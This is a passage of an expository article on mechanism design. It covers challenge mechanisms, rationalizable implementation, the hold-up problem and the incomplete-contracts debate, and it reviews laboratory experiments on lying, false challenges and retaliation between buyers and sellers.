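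Chen and colleagues prove that SR mechanisms fully implement any choice rule under initial rationalizability. Sun calls this the weakest rationalizability concept for multi-stage games, so the result also holds under more demanding concepts, including subgame perfection. Sun also uses Abreu and Matsushima's method to make the payments arbitrarily small, but this again requires agents to reason through more steps. A designer therefore has to decide whether she trusts the agents more to pay large fines or to think many steps ahead.

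### Doubts about the other agent, and doubts about oneself

The SR mechanism works well with the signals that made honesty fail in the challenge game. The buyer is a much better judge than the seller, whose signal is wrong in 1% of sales. A seller who saw "high" thinks it 99% likely that the buyer saw "high" too. She must report before she hears his report, so she cannot use it to correct her own signal. With these numbers, honest reporting is best for her whatever the buyer announces, and given that she reports honestly, it is best for him too.

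Honest parties receive different signals, and so disagree, in about 1% of sales. The buyer then faces the test, and the seller usually ends up with −9 although she reported what she saw. This lowers her average payoff per sale by about 0.2. Both this loss and the lying disappear as errors become rarer. In the challenge game, lying had to continue at a low rate even in the good equilibrium.

The other pattern of signals, in which a low signal is almost certainly right whoever received it, is still a problem. Suppose both parties say "low" whatever they saw. If the seller unexpectedly says "high", a buyer who also saw "high" may treat her report as a mistake by someone who saw "low", as he did with an unexpected challenge, and refuse to buy the good for 6. That leaves her with −9 instead of 10. If the buyer says "high" himself, he gets about −1 instead of about 4. Neither has a reason to say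 "high", so the good always sells for 10.

The difference is whether the buyer would change his mind about his own preferences if he knew what the seller knows. Sun's robustness theorem assumes that he would not. Each agent must be almost sure of his own preferences, and remain so whatever the others turn out to know. Under this condition, all the outcomes that survive deletion approach the right one as the doubts shrink. The agents may be slightly wrong about each other's preferences and beliefs, and the designer doesn't need to know how they are wrong.

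The 2012 impossibility theorem also applies to the SR mechanism, but its proof relies on agents who revise their view of their own preferences after an unexpected move. The condition in Sun's theorem excludes such agents, so the two results are compatible. The mechanism is therefore a good choice for selling a painting but a doubtful one for selling a machine with hidden faults.

### Agents who may have been bribed

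The discussion so far has assumed that every agent is nearly right about the situation. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, by Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici, allows for a small chance that an agent has entirely different preferences, for the other agents' beliefs about that chance, and for agents for whom learning the state is costly.

Their example is a CEO who needs two experts to tell her whether a contract is sound. An obvious scheme pays both experts a fixed bonus if their answers match. Suppose there are many circumstances, numbered from 0, each slightly less likely than the one before. In circumstance 0 only, somebody has bribed expert 1 to say "flawed". Expert 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Expert 1 recognizes 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on.

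In circumstance 1, expert 2 thinks it slightly more likely than not that expert 1 took a bribe, so he says "flawed" to match him. Expert 1, who knows only that the circumstance is 1 or 2, thinks it slightly more likely to be 1, so he says "flawed" too. The same reasoning applies to each further circumstance in turn, so no one reviews the contract and both experts always call it flawed, however rare the bribe is. The robustness theorem for the SR mechanism does not cover this situation, because some agents are far from sure about the others.

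Pei and Strulovici solve the problem by treating the answers unequally. Suppose the contract is sound with probability 30% and a review costs an expert 3. Each expert sends one of three messages, and the table shows the CEO's decision and each expert's bonus.

| | "Flawed" | "Sound" | "I am biased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Flawed"** | don't sign, 150 | don't sign, 0 | don't sign, 100 |
| **"Sound"** | don't sign, 0 | sign, 200 | sign, 0 |
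| **"I am biased"** | don't sign, 100 | sign, 0 | sign, 100 |

The status quo message is "flawed", which reports the likelier state. An expert bribed to block the contract can still do so, but he has limited influence on the others because agreement on "sound" pays more than agreement on "flawed". With these bonuses, an unbiased expert reviews the contract and reports honestly unless he thinks there is more than about a 54% chance that the other will say "flawed" regardless. The lie can therefore spread from one circumstance to the next only if the next is at most 84% as likely. Together, the circumstances it reaches are only about six times as likely as the bribe, so a rare bribe can do little damage.

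An expert bribed to get the contract signed cannot do it alone, because one report of "flawed" stops it. If he is willing to review the contract, he has no reason to call a flawed one sound, since he would lose his bonus for nothing. If he finds the review too much trouble, he can say "I am biased", which leads to the same decision as "sound". Saying this earns him 100 whenever the other expert says "flawed", which happens 70% of the time. Saying "sound" earns him 200, but only 30% of the time. He therefore admits his bias, and an honest expert who disagrees with him still gets a bonus.

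With more states, the mechanism has one message for the most likely state and two for each of the others. It handles much larger departures from the designer's assumptions than the SR mechanism does, but it guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is good. In another equilibrium, neither expert reviews the contract, both say "flawed" and each collects 150. Pei and Strulovici prove that every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody learns the state if learning costs enough, or if the agents do not themselves care about the state. A designer who has to pay disinterested experts to find out the facts therefore cannot achieve full implementation with a finite mechanism.

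### Two agents without a common punishment

Both the SR mechanism and the 2022 mechanism rely on money. Without it, and with only one round of reports, rationalizability is a demanding standard. In a one-round game, an agent's strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of strategies that are not best replies to any belief about the other agents' surviving strategies. Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* explains that Nash equilibrium, unlike rationalizability, also requires each agent's beliefs about the others to be correct.

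Maskin monotonicity is still necessary. A further problem is that an agent who already receives his worst outcome in some state has no reason to tell the truth there. The designer should ignore him in that state, but she does not know which state has occurred. With two agents there is no majority to rely on, but for three or more, Xiong constructs a mechanism in which the agents' reports together determine whom to ignore, and gives the exact condition for implementing a rule.

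*Two-player rationalizable implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2025) gives the exact condition for the two-player case. When the reports differ, the designer cannot tell who is lying, so she needs an outcome that rewards neither player for lying. If two parties with opposite preferences must choose an arbitrator, every such outcome may leave the first party as well off as the right arbitrator would, rather than strictly worse off.

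Under Nash equilibrium, this can be enough. He has no reason to lie, and if he does, the other party may want to change her report, so the disagreement is not an equilibrium. Under rationalizability, the lie is a best reply to her honest report, so it survives deletion, and so does her honest report. They can therefore end up with the disagreement outcome without either making a mistake. To prevent this, the designer has to give them the right outcome even when they disagree in this way. But the same pair of reports may then be an unwanted equilibrium in a third state, where that outcome is wrong. Jain and colleagues give an example of a rule that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium but not in rationalizable strategies.

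Their condition uses a list, called a deception, of the reports that each agent might make in each state. The list must always include the truth. If two states call for different outcomes, the same pair of reports must not be possible in both, because the designer could not then tell which outcome to choose. They show how to construct such a list step by step. Earlier conditions required a suitable way of sorting the states into groups but gave no method for finding it, and even ten states can be sorted in 115,975 ways.

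Disagreements between the two agents' reports are no longer a problem if some outcome is always strictly worse for both than the right one. A fine that each pays to an outsider is such an outcome, as long as the two do not agree to keep the money instead.

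## Renegotiation, collusion and the dispute over incomplete contracts

An influential theory of why firms own assets assumes that no contract can reward people for things a court cannot check. Challenge mechanisms seem to provide such rewards, so whether two parties would really pay a fine to an outsider matters for that theory as well as for the design of these games.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose the seller of the 10/14 good can spend 3 in advance to raise its value to the buyer from 10 to 14. The investment is worthwhile because it adds 4. But without a contract, the parties face the hold-up problem, because they bargain over the price once the good exists, when she has already spent the 3. If they split the gains from trade equally, the price is 7 for the better good and 5 for the worse one. She would spend 3 to earn an extra 2, so she does not invest, and the parties miss a net gain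 of 1.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that could save money by locating next to a coal mine. The plant and the mine can sign a long-term contract on quantity and price, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter later. Ten years later, coal with a high ash content may turn out to be cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn. If the contract allows such coal, the mine's owner can demand a high price for anything cleaner, because the plant has no other supplier nearby. A plant owner who foresees this may build somewhere else.

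Hart's remedy, which he developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, is ownership. An incomplete contract leaves some decisions open, and the owner of the asset makes them. If the plant's owner buys the mine, he can order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses. But the manager now needs his permission to try a better way of digging, and he can claim part of the savings, so she has less reason to look for one. Who should own the mine depends on whose investment matters more. Hart and two colleagues applied the same reasoning to private prisons, whose owners can save money by hiring unqualified guards if the contract does not rule it out.

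### Why a challenge mechanism threatens this theory

The theory of incomplete contracts needs a reason why the parties do not write a better contract. The usual reasons are that nobody can describe every future possibility and that courts cannot check values and costs. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole accept both points and argue that rational parties can get around these limits.

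The theory already assumes that the plant's owner stays away from the mine because he can foresee how much hold-up would cost him. Maskin and Tirole argue that anyone who can do that can also forecast his future payoffs, even if he cannot describe the physical events behind them. The parties can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs, for example by setting the price equal to the value of whichever good they turn out to need, and describe the good once they know what it is. A challenge mechanism then gives them a reason to report the values truthfully. Maskin and Tirole call the result an irrelevance theorem, because the difficulty of describing the future does not make the parties worse off. The exceptions are facts that affect nobody's later choices, such as the colour of the widget.

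In the full mechanism, one party has to list every feasible action and what each is worth to both of them, which would take a lot of work. Maskin and Tirole show that the parties can almost always skip it. One proposes a single action and a payment, and the other either accepts or pays a small fee to start the full mechanism. Both can predict the outcome of the full mechanism, so the proposal matches it to within the amount of the fee.

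Hart shows how such a mechanism could replace ownership of the mine. Suppose, to put numbers on his example, that the coal costs the manager 10 to supply, or 6 if she finds a better method. If she owned the mine, she could sell the coal elsewhere and end up with 15 if her cost is 10 and 17 if it is 6, so ownership would let her keep 2 of the 4 she saves. A contract can give her the same incentive by paying her 25 if her cost is 10 and 23 if it is 6. She would like to claim a cost of 10 in both cases, but if the plant's owner disputes her claim, she pays a fine and may then supply the coal for 8, which she does only if her cost is 6.

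*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) goes further and lets both parties invest. Suppose the seller can spend 3 to raise the good's value from 10 to 14, and the buyer can spend 3 on an input that lowers the seller's production cost from 6 to 2. Let the price be the value plus the cost, minus 8. If both invest, the price is 8 and each gains 6 before subtracting the 3 they spent. If only the seller doesn't invest, the price drops to 4 and she gains 2. If only the buyer doesn't invest, the price rises to 12 and he gains 2. Each party bears the full effect of his or her own decision, whereas ownership strengthens one party's incentive and weakens the other's.

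Maskin and Tirole argue that the difficulty of describing the future cannot by itself explain ownership, but they do not conclude that ownership is unimportant. Tirole (1999) calls this a tension between two common assumptions, that people are rational and that contracts are costly to write. He also argues that theorists could explain ownership and authority without assuming incomplete contracts. For instance, if people respond little to money, a contract can do little to compensate them for decisions they dislike, so the parties care mainly about who decides.

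### How renegotiation undoes the test

The mechanisms work only if the parties carry out the contract even when both would rather not. Suppose a contract sets a price of 13.90 for a good worth 14 to the buyer and lets him refuse. If the parties could not renegotiate, he would buy and gain 0.10, and the contract would protect the seller's investment. If they can, he can refuse, wait, and then bargain the price down to 7, as if there had been no contract.

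The challenge game fails in a similar way. Suppose the buyer has said "low" about a good worth 14, the seller has challenged him, and no money has changed hands yet. If he accepts the counter-offer, he ends up with −1 and she gets 15. If he refuses, each of them ends up with −2 and a third party receives 18. Both would then rather cancel the contract and keep the 18, which leaves each with 7 if they split it equally. The buyer would therefore refuse, so the seller, who would get 7 from challenging and 10 from keeping quiet, does not challenge. The buyer always says "low", the good always sells for 10, and the seller gains nothing by investing. With no contract, investing would have raised her price by 2.

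Splitting the 18 differently would not fix the mechanism. The buyer refuses the counter-offer if he can get more than 1 of the 18, so the seller would have to take at least 17. But she could then profit from false challenges. When the good is worth 10 and an honest buyer refuses the counter-offer, she ends up with −4, and receiving 17 would raise that to 13, more than the 10 she gets by not challenging. The problem also remains if the buyer has already paid his fine and cannot get it back. Half of the seller's 9 would leave him with 2.50 after refusing, which is still better than the −1 he gets by accepting.

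Maskin and Moore prove that a cleverer contract would not help much. They assume that the parties are risk-neutral, that they always renegotiate a wasteful outcome into an efficient one, and that both can predict how the bargaining would go. Write *P*₁₄ and *P*₁₀ for the total the buyer pays in equilibrium when the good is worth 14 and 10. Now suppose he plays as he would for a good worth 10 while the seller plays as she would for a good worth 14. The contract must prescribe something for this case. In general, it prescribes trade at a price *r* with probability λ, and otherwise no trade and a payment *s*. After "no trade" they bargain and trade anyway, for another 7 or 5. For neither of them to gain by such a deviation, we need

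*P*₁₄ ≤ λ*r* + (1 − λ)(*s* + 7),

*P*₁₀ ≥ λ*r* + (1 − λ)(*s* + 5).

If the buyer's payment for a good worth 14 were higher than the first line allows, he would play as if it were worth 10. If the payment for a good worth 10 were lower than the second line allows, the seller would play as if it were worth 14. Subtracting gives *P*₁₄ − *P*₁₀ ≤ 2(1 − λ) ≤ 2. The seller recovers at most half of the 4 that she adds, so she will not spend 3. The result holds for both one-round and stage mechanisms. It depends on equal bargaining strength, since a seller who could win three-quarters of the gains in bargaining would get up to 3.

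Renegotiation does not stop the buyer from revealing what the good is worth. If he can buy it for 6 and knows that refusing would lead to a price of 7 when the good is worth 14 and 5 when it is worth 10, he accepts in the first case and refuses in the second, so the test still separates the two values. But renegotiation makes it impossible to punish both parties at once, because they always have the whole value of the good to divide, and one can lose only what the other gains. A designer therefore cannot deter both lying and false challenges.

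### Paying an outsider

The punishment would work again if an outsider really kept the money. In an example from Maskin and Moore, the seller announces the good's value to the buyer. If she says 10, they trade at 10. If she says 14, the buyer can either agree and pay 14 or object. If he objects, the contract prescribes no sale and he pays 8 to the outsider. The two then bargain, and he buys the good for 7 if it is worth 14 to him, or for 5 if it is worth 10. Their gains are as follows, with the buyer's listed first:

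| | Value is 14 | Value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller says 10 | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Seller says 14, buyer agrees | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Seller says 14, buyer objects | −1, 7 | −3, 5 |

The buyer objects only if the seller has exaggerated. The seller would then get 5 instead of 10, so she tells the truth. The price rises by the full 4, and she invests.

The buyer and seller can renegotiate the sale freely, provided that they have no access to the 8. But the buyer could make a secret deal with the outsider. If he got back more than 1 of his 8, he would object to every price of 14, true or not. Hart and Moore pointed out this problem in 1988, and theorists have often used it to dismiss third parties altogether.

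Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), answer that a secret deal also needs someone to enforce it. Suppose the outsider has promised to share any fine with the buyer, then claims that no fine was paid. The judge enforcing their deal did not see the original proceedings. He could ask both of them what happened, but a past payment does not change what either of them wants now, so no test can reveal who is lying. This limit, which also prevents mechanisms from eliciting sunk costs, protects the mechanism from colluders.

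For this to work, the original contract must prescribe the same trade whatever the parties report, since otherwise the trade would reveal their reports. Baliga and Sjöström also let a party who suspects a conspiracy send a message exposing it, which removes equilibria in which the other two collude against him. Their argument assumes that colluders need a judge to enforce their agreement, but a buyer and an outsider who do business together every year could share the money on trust.

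### Gambles and promises not to renegotiate

Without an outsider, the parties need a punishment that hurts one of them without enriching the other. Maskin proposes that when a challenge fails, a coin toss decides whether the challenger pays the accused a large sum or receives the same sum from him. The expected payment is zero, so a risk-neutral accused party gains nothing by making a justified challenge fail.

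A challenger who dislikes risk is still worse off. Suppose she has 100 and values her wealth by its logarithm. Tossing a coin to win or lose 60 leaves her with 160 or 40, which she values the same as a certain 80, so the toss is as bad for her as a fine of 20. Tossing for 80 is as bad as a fine of 40.

The toss must happen before the parties can cancel it, so Maskin suggests that the accused answer the test by pressing a key on a computer, which makes the toss at once. The parties could still cancel the toss before he answers. If the challenge is justified, the challenger will not agree to this, because she expects the challenge to succeed and cancelling would only give the accused a reason to refuse the test option. If the challenge is false, both want to cancel, but the accused will charge her for his consent, and if the stakes are high enough she would have done better not to challenge.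 Maskin and Tirole prove that a mechanism of this kind survives renegotiation when the parties are risk-averse and there is no limit on payments, even if nobody can describe the future in advance.

A gamble must be very large to punish people who can easily bear risk. If the challenger had 10,000 instead of 100, the toss would have to be for about 632 to hurt as much as a fine of 20, and large firms may hardly mind such a toss. Hart also pointed out that a party could insure against the toss with a risk-neutral outsider. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could keep secret how the randomizing device works, so an insurer would not know what he was insuring. Maskin and Moore note in their joint paper that they disagree about whether such gambles are practical.

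The two sides also disagree about whether the parties could commit not to renegotiate. Moore argues that a court acts only when somebody sues, so nobody will stop two parties who both want to tear up their contract. Maskin and Tirole point out that irrevocable trusts exist, and suggest that the parties register the contract publicly and play the mechanism in front of an arbitrator, as some labour negotiators already do. To prevent a secret second contract, the original could let either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of it. Neither would then dare to sign one, because the other would be tempted to report it. Hart objects that the parties could instead trade through a middleman, under new contracts that would not count as second contracts. Maskin and Tirole answer that the original contract could ban these trades too, with the ban taking effect only after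 somebody has departed from equilibrium.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, respond to the critique with a model in which contracts are rigorously incomplete. The parties are risk-neutral and can always renegotiate, and the number of possible states is vast. Maskin reports that in this model, as in a similar one by Ilya Segal, a mechanism does no better than having no contract. Ownership then matters again. But Hart later wrote that the result requires risk-neutral parties, no third parties, and no deadline after which renegotiation must stop, and that he did not feel very comfortable with these assumptions. The model also cannot explain why some firms fail to reach efficient deals even after the facts are known, except when one side lacks money.

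Maskin and Tirole concede that renegotiation is common and important in practice, but they object that nobody has explained why fully rational people would leave themselves open to it.

### Ownership when only the buyer knows the value

Aghion and colleagues defend ownership differently. They argue that even slight doubts about the state weaken the case for challenge mechanisms. They also consider the case where only the buyer learns what the good is worth, so the seller cannot challenge him at all.

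Suppose that by spending 1 the seller can raise the chance that the good is worth 14 to the buyer, rather than 10, from 25% to 75%. This adds 2 to its average value, so she should invest, and she will if she receives at least 2 more for the better good. But if the buyer gets the good whatever he reports, he will always report the value with the lower price. To make him pay 2 more for the better good, the contract must leave the good unsold at least one time in seven when he reports 10, because a buyer who values it at 14 then loses 14 × 1/7 = 2 by lying. Alternatively, an outsider could take 2 of the seller's money whenever the buyer reports 10. Either way, the parties lose something whenever the good is worth 10, which happens a quarter of the time even if she invests.

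Now suppose the seller owns the good and could get 10 for it elsewhere. The contract lets the buyer take it for 13.90, and she keeps it if he declines. He buys only if it is worth 14 to him, so she gets 13.90 or 10. Investing costs her 1 and raises what she gets by 1.95 on average, and no value is lost. Aghion and colleagues prove that no mechanism without such an outside option can come close to full efficiency in their setting, and they interpret the outside option as ownership.

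The example works perfectly because the good is worth as much elsewhere as it is to the buyer who values it least. If the seller could get only 6 for it elsewhere, each refusal would waste 4 unless the two renegotiated. The argument also departs somewhat from the theory that Maskin and Tirole criticized. In that theory both parties know the value, but this argument justifies ownership by assuming that they do not.

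### Why such clauses are rare

Maskin himself asked why "the market for institutions has not stepped into the breach". If two parties could end hold-up with a page of rules, lawyers ought to be offering those rules to clients. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart wrote that he knew of no real contract containing such a mechanism.

One possible answer is that judges would not understand or enforce it. Hart doubts this, because many judges are clever and would have learned by now. The cost of drafting complicated clauses does not seem to fully explain it either. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists, many of which transfer control to the investor if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. People do write complicated conditions into contracts when a court can check them.

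Hart's answer is that people are not fully rational, and his later work drops the assumption that they are. Maskin also thinks it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs as well as his mechanism requires. Maskin and Tirole add that if a simple contract is only slightly worse for the parties than the ideal one, even slight limits on their rationality could lead them to choose the simple one. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, suggest retaliation as a further reason, since most pairs in their experiment opted out of the mechanism when they could.

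Some familiar arrangements come close to these mechanisms. Maskin mentions auctions and options, and the counter-offer in the 10/14 game is an option to buy. Maskin and Tirole see a resemblance in tenure reviews and regulatory hearings, where a decision depends on what several people choose to report. Their proposed registered contract would not need an arbitrator, as long as the parties' moves left a record that a court could check afterwards. Baliga and Sjöström note that a computer program could replace the judge, collecting the reports and selecting the outcome. But like Moore and Repullo, Maskin and Tirole offer their general mechanisms to show what is possible, and do not claim that anybody uses them or should.

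## What happens in the laboratory

Hart knew of no real contract that contains a challenge mechanism, so the evidence on how people behave under these mechanisms comes from experiments with students, who keep part of the money they win.

### How many steps people reason

Some mechanisms keep fines small by requiring many steps of reasoning. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested two of them with pairs of players who each pick *a* or *b*. Each player gets 200 points if both pick *b*, 100 if both pick *a*, and nothing if they differ. The planner wants both to pick *a*.

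The experimenters split this choice into ten pieces, each worth a tenth of the points, and added a fine of 50. In the simultaneous version, which follows Abreu and Matsushima, both players write down their ten choices at the same time, and whoever picks *b* earliest pays the fine. In the sequential version, which follows Glazer and Perry, the players take turns, and whoever picks *b* last pays it.

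In theory, both players pick *a* ten times in either version. The fine is larger than the 20 points at stake in any one piece, so we can reason piece by piece, as we did for the buyer and the seller with their 100 lines. In the sequential version, the reasoning starts from the last piece and works backwards.

The 174 business students played 17 rounds, the first three for practice, and faced a new opponent in almost every round. In the paid rounds, only 15% of the simultaneous games and 10% of the sequential ones ended with both players picking *a* throughout. At least 95% of the students' strategies passed the first step of the reasoning, but the students stopped after a few steps, and at first they typically picked *a* in only three or four of the ten pieces. With practice, more games ended as predicted, reaching 30% of the simultaneous games and 18% of the sequential ones in the last round.

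Glazer and Perry had argued that taking turns would make the reasoning easier, but these results don't show that. The test was hard, however, because the planner wanted an outcome that both players liked less, as in Moore and Repullo's team that would rather shirk. Two players who picked *b* throughout the simultaneous game still earned 150 each after the fine. Sefton and Yavaş, who ran a similar experiment in 1996, called this an "extremely special implementation problem". In their experiment, versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than a version with 4, even though only the longer ones should work in theory. Dividing a decision into many pieces to shrink the fines therefore doesn't seem worthwhile, at least with inexperienced players. Later experiments on challenge games used ones that need only two steps of backward reasoning.

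### Buyers who expect false accusations

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues used the game described earlier. The good is worth 70 or 20, an honest buyer pays half its value, and taking revenge means giving up many points. The seller can also challenge a report of "high". The buyer then pays the usual fine of 25 and may buy the good for 75, which is more than it can be worth. When the good is worth 70, the gains in points are as follows.

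| How the game ends | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| "High", challenge, buyer accepts | −30 | 100 |
| "High", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| "Low", no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

The experimenters recruited 348 students in Melbourne. Each student played 20 rounds as either a buyer or a seller and never had the same partner twice within either half. Ten points were worth one Australian dollar. In half of the rounds, both parties knew the value for certain.

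In those rounds, the last two moves went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest reports. Buyers accepted the counter-offer more than 90% of the time after lying and almost never after telling the truth. But when the good was worth 70, buyers still said "low" in 30.8% of cases. The rate fell with practice and then settled at about 25%.

Given how often sellers actually challenged, a buyer who lied and then accepted the counter-offer could expect about 23 points from a sale, while an honest buyer could expect about 33. The buyers' beliefs explain much of the lying. Those who thought that a seller would always challenge an honest "high" were 59 percentage points more likely to lie than those who thought she never would. An honest buyer who is challenged loses at least 25 points, whereas a liar can be sure of earning 20.

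In a further experiment with 90 people, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate forecasts of what sellers would do.

| | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges an honest "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Seller challenges a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

At the average forecasts, telling the truth would earn a buyer about 17 points and lying about 37. At the actual rates, telling the truth earns about 30 and lying 26. Even among buyers who told the truth, the forecasts implied in 72.7% of cases that lying would have earned more. These buyers seem to have been honest because they disliked lying, like many of the workers in Brown, Park and Velez's experiment, rather than because of the fines.

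Experience did little to correct the fear. About a quarter of the buyers lied in every one of the last ten rounds, and these buyers told almost two-thirds of all the lies. A buyer who always says "low" never finds out how sellers respond to "high".

To check that fear caused the lying, the experimenters ran four sessions with 82 people in which sellers could not challenge "high". Lying fell to 7.1% among those who played under these rules in the second half of a session and knew the value for certain. The 10/14 game already has this rule, because a report of "high" ends it. But the rule protects only the highest report from challenge. If the good could also have a middle value, an honest report of it would have to be open to challenge. If the seller's costs could vary too, so would some of her reports.

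### Slightly unreliable signals

In the other half of the rounds, each party drew a ball from a container of 20 and had to infer the value from its colour. With 5% noise, the container worth 70 held 19 red balls and 1 blue one, and the container worth 20 held the reverse. With 10% noise, two balls in each container had the wrong colour. Buyers who saw a red ball said "low" 45.9% of the time with 5% noise and 52.2% with 10%, and practice did not reduce these rates. In four extra sessions, buyers lied about as often with 1% noise as with 5%.

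This supports the claim by Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues that tiny doubts can do a lot of damage, but the damage arose somewhat differently than in their example. There, the buyer gets away with lying because the seller concludes that her own signal was wrong. In the laboratory, sellers who had seen a red ball still challenged 85.2% of "low" reports with 5% noise and 88.6% with 10%, so lying was still unprofitable. Mainly, the buyers' expectations changed. The share who thought that a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4% to 25.4%, and the share who thought she would never challenge an honest "high" fell from 48.1% to 36.1%.

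Noise also led sellers to make more false challenges. The two parties' signals were equally reliable, so when they conflicted, the good was worth 45 on average. A buyer who had seen a blue ball and honestly said "low" might infer from a challenge that the seller had seen a red one, and so buy at 25. Sellers who had seen a blue ball could exploit this, and they challenged honest reports of "low" about 20% of the time, up from 4.8%. Buyers accepted almost 30% of these false challenges, up from 2.4%.

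The experimenters calculated an equilibrium for traders who care only about money, in which there are false challenges but no buyers lie. To predict lying too, they had to assume that buyers resent being challenged and are willing to give up some money to punish it. When they banned challenges to "high" but kept 10% noise, lying fell to 27%, so the fear of false accusations explains only part of the lying.

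### Revenge at two cents on the dollar

Revenge cost much less in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues. Their game starts with a hold-up problem. The seller chooses low effort, which costs her 30 and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer, or high effort, which costs her 120 and produces a good worth 260. The buyer sees the value and announces a number from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The price is 70 plus three-quarters of the amount by which his announcement exceeds 100.

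If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and may buy the good for 5 more than the value he announced. If he accepts, she gets that price and his fine. If he refuses, she also pays a fine of 250, and the arbitrator destroys the good.

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the seller chooses high effort, the buyer announces 260 and pays 190, and each gains 70. Without the mechanism, the buyer would announce 100 whatever the value, so the seller would choose low effort, and they would gain 50 and 40. The mechanism should raise their joint gain from 90 to 140.

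In the first ten rounds, which covered 460 buyer-seller pairings, the joint gain averaged 7. Sellers chose high effort only 57% of the time. After high effort, buyers reported the value truthfully in 37% of cases and understated it by 60 or less in 54%. Sellers challenged about a quarter of these small lies, and did so less often as the rounds went on. After challenges to lies of any size, buyers refused 43 of 52 counter-offers, and each refusal meant that both parties paid the large fine and the good was lost.

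In the next ten rounds, either party could drop the mechanism before the seller chose her effort, and in 65% of pairings at least one of them did. Pairs without the mechanism earned 94.1 together, compared with 56.4 for pairs that kept it. Buyers dropped it far more often than sellers. A seller can always protect herself by choosing low effort and never challenging, but a buyer cannot rule out a challenge.

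The players here predicted each other well, unlike the buyers in the 70/20 game. Most buyers (82%) thought a seller would be unlikely to challenge a report of 240 for a good worth 260, or would never do so. Most sellers who faced a small lie after high effort (72%) thought the buyer would be unlikely to accept the counter-offer, or would never do so.

They expected this because revenge cost the buyer so little. A buyer who reports 240 for a good worth 260 saves 15 on the price. If the seller challenges him, he pays 250 and can buy the good for 245. Accepting leaves him with −235 and refusing with −250, so refusing costs him 15. It costs the seller 745, who pays 250 instead of receiving 495. The buyer gives up about 2 cents for every dollar of harm, compared with 60 cents in the 70/20 game.

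The fine grid of possible reports is part of the reason, because a buyer loses little by choosing wrongly in a test between two close values. A buyer who understates by one step of 20 gains at most 20 by accepting, whereas accepting was worth 45 in the 70/20 game. Allowing more possible values makes the mechanism more useful, but it also means that retaliating costs the buyer less.

### A model of resentment

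Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, trace the failure to negative reciprocity, the wish to hurt someone who has acted unkindly. Their model, set out in the *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), assumes that each player maximises

own money − ψ × λ × the other player's money.

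The number ψ is the most he would pay, when fully aggrieved, to take one unit of money from the other player. The number λ measures how aggrieved he is on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if he expects at least what the contract promised him, and 1 if he expects the worst the other player could do to him.

A buyer who faces a challenge is fully aggrieved, because he gets far less than the 70 that the contract promised and the seller can no longer help him. He refuses the counter-offer if he would pay more than about 2 cents to take a dollar from her (745ψ > 15).

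The seller can be resentful too, but her revenge is expensive. Suppose the buyer has reported 240 and she knows he would refuse the counter-offer. If she keeps quiet, she gets 175 and he gets 85. If she challenges, each of them gets −250, so the challenge costs her 425 and him 335. She challenges only if she would pay more than $1.27 to take a dollar from him, which people very rarely do. Revenge costs the seller more than the buyer because she can still avoid her fine when she decides whether to take it, while he has already paid his.

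Fehr and colleagues prove that if the price varies with the value, every mechanism of this type has some combinations of tempers for which the buyer lies in every equilibrium, whatever the fines and counter-offers. This is true even if buyers and sellers are equally likely to be vindictive. If each player knows only his own temper, the model can also explain why sellers sometimes challenge small lies. A calm buyer may tell the same lie as an angry one, so a seller may risk a challenge in the hope that her buyer is calm.

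### Anger or error

After high effort and a small lie, buyers refused 94.4% of counter-offers. A wrong choice cost them only 15, but carelessness would not explain so many refusals, because someone who makes random mistakes still chooses the better option at least half the time. The players' personalities also fit the resentment account. Two weeks before the experiment, participants answered a questionnaire about their readiness to punish hostile acts. Buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort, as one would expect if they knew they would refuse the counter-offer. The scores did not predict which sellers would challenge, which is consistent with revenge being expensive for sellers.

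To reduce misunderstandings, the experimenters gave another 80 people intensive training. The instructions explained the other party's financial incentives, and the participants first played six rounds against a computer that always made the most profitable choice. Sellers then chose high effort 78% of the time. After high effort, only 19% of buyers told small lies, and sellers challenged 72% of those lies.

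Fehr and colleagues conclude that training did not reduce retaliation, but it seems to have done so. After high effort and a small lie, trained buyers refused 23 of 42 counter-offers (55%), compared with 94% for untrained buyers. So confusion probably accounted for some of the refusals, or made buyers angrier when a challenge surprised them. Even with training, the joint gain averaged 54.5, well below the 90 that a pair could earn without the mechanism, because sellers now challenged more often and about half of the challenges still ended with both parties paying the fine.

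### Changing the prices and the fine

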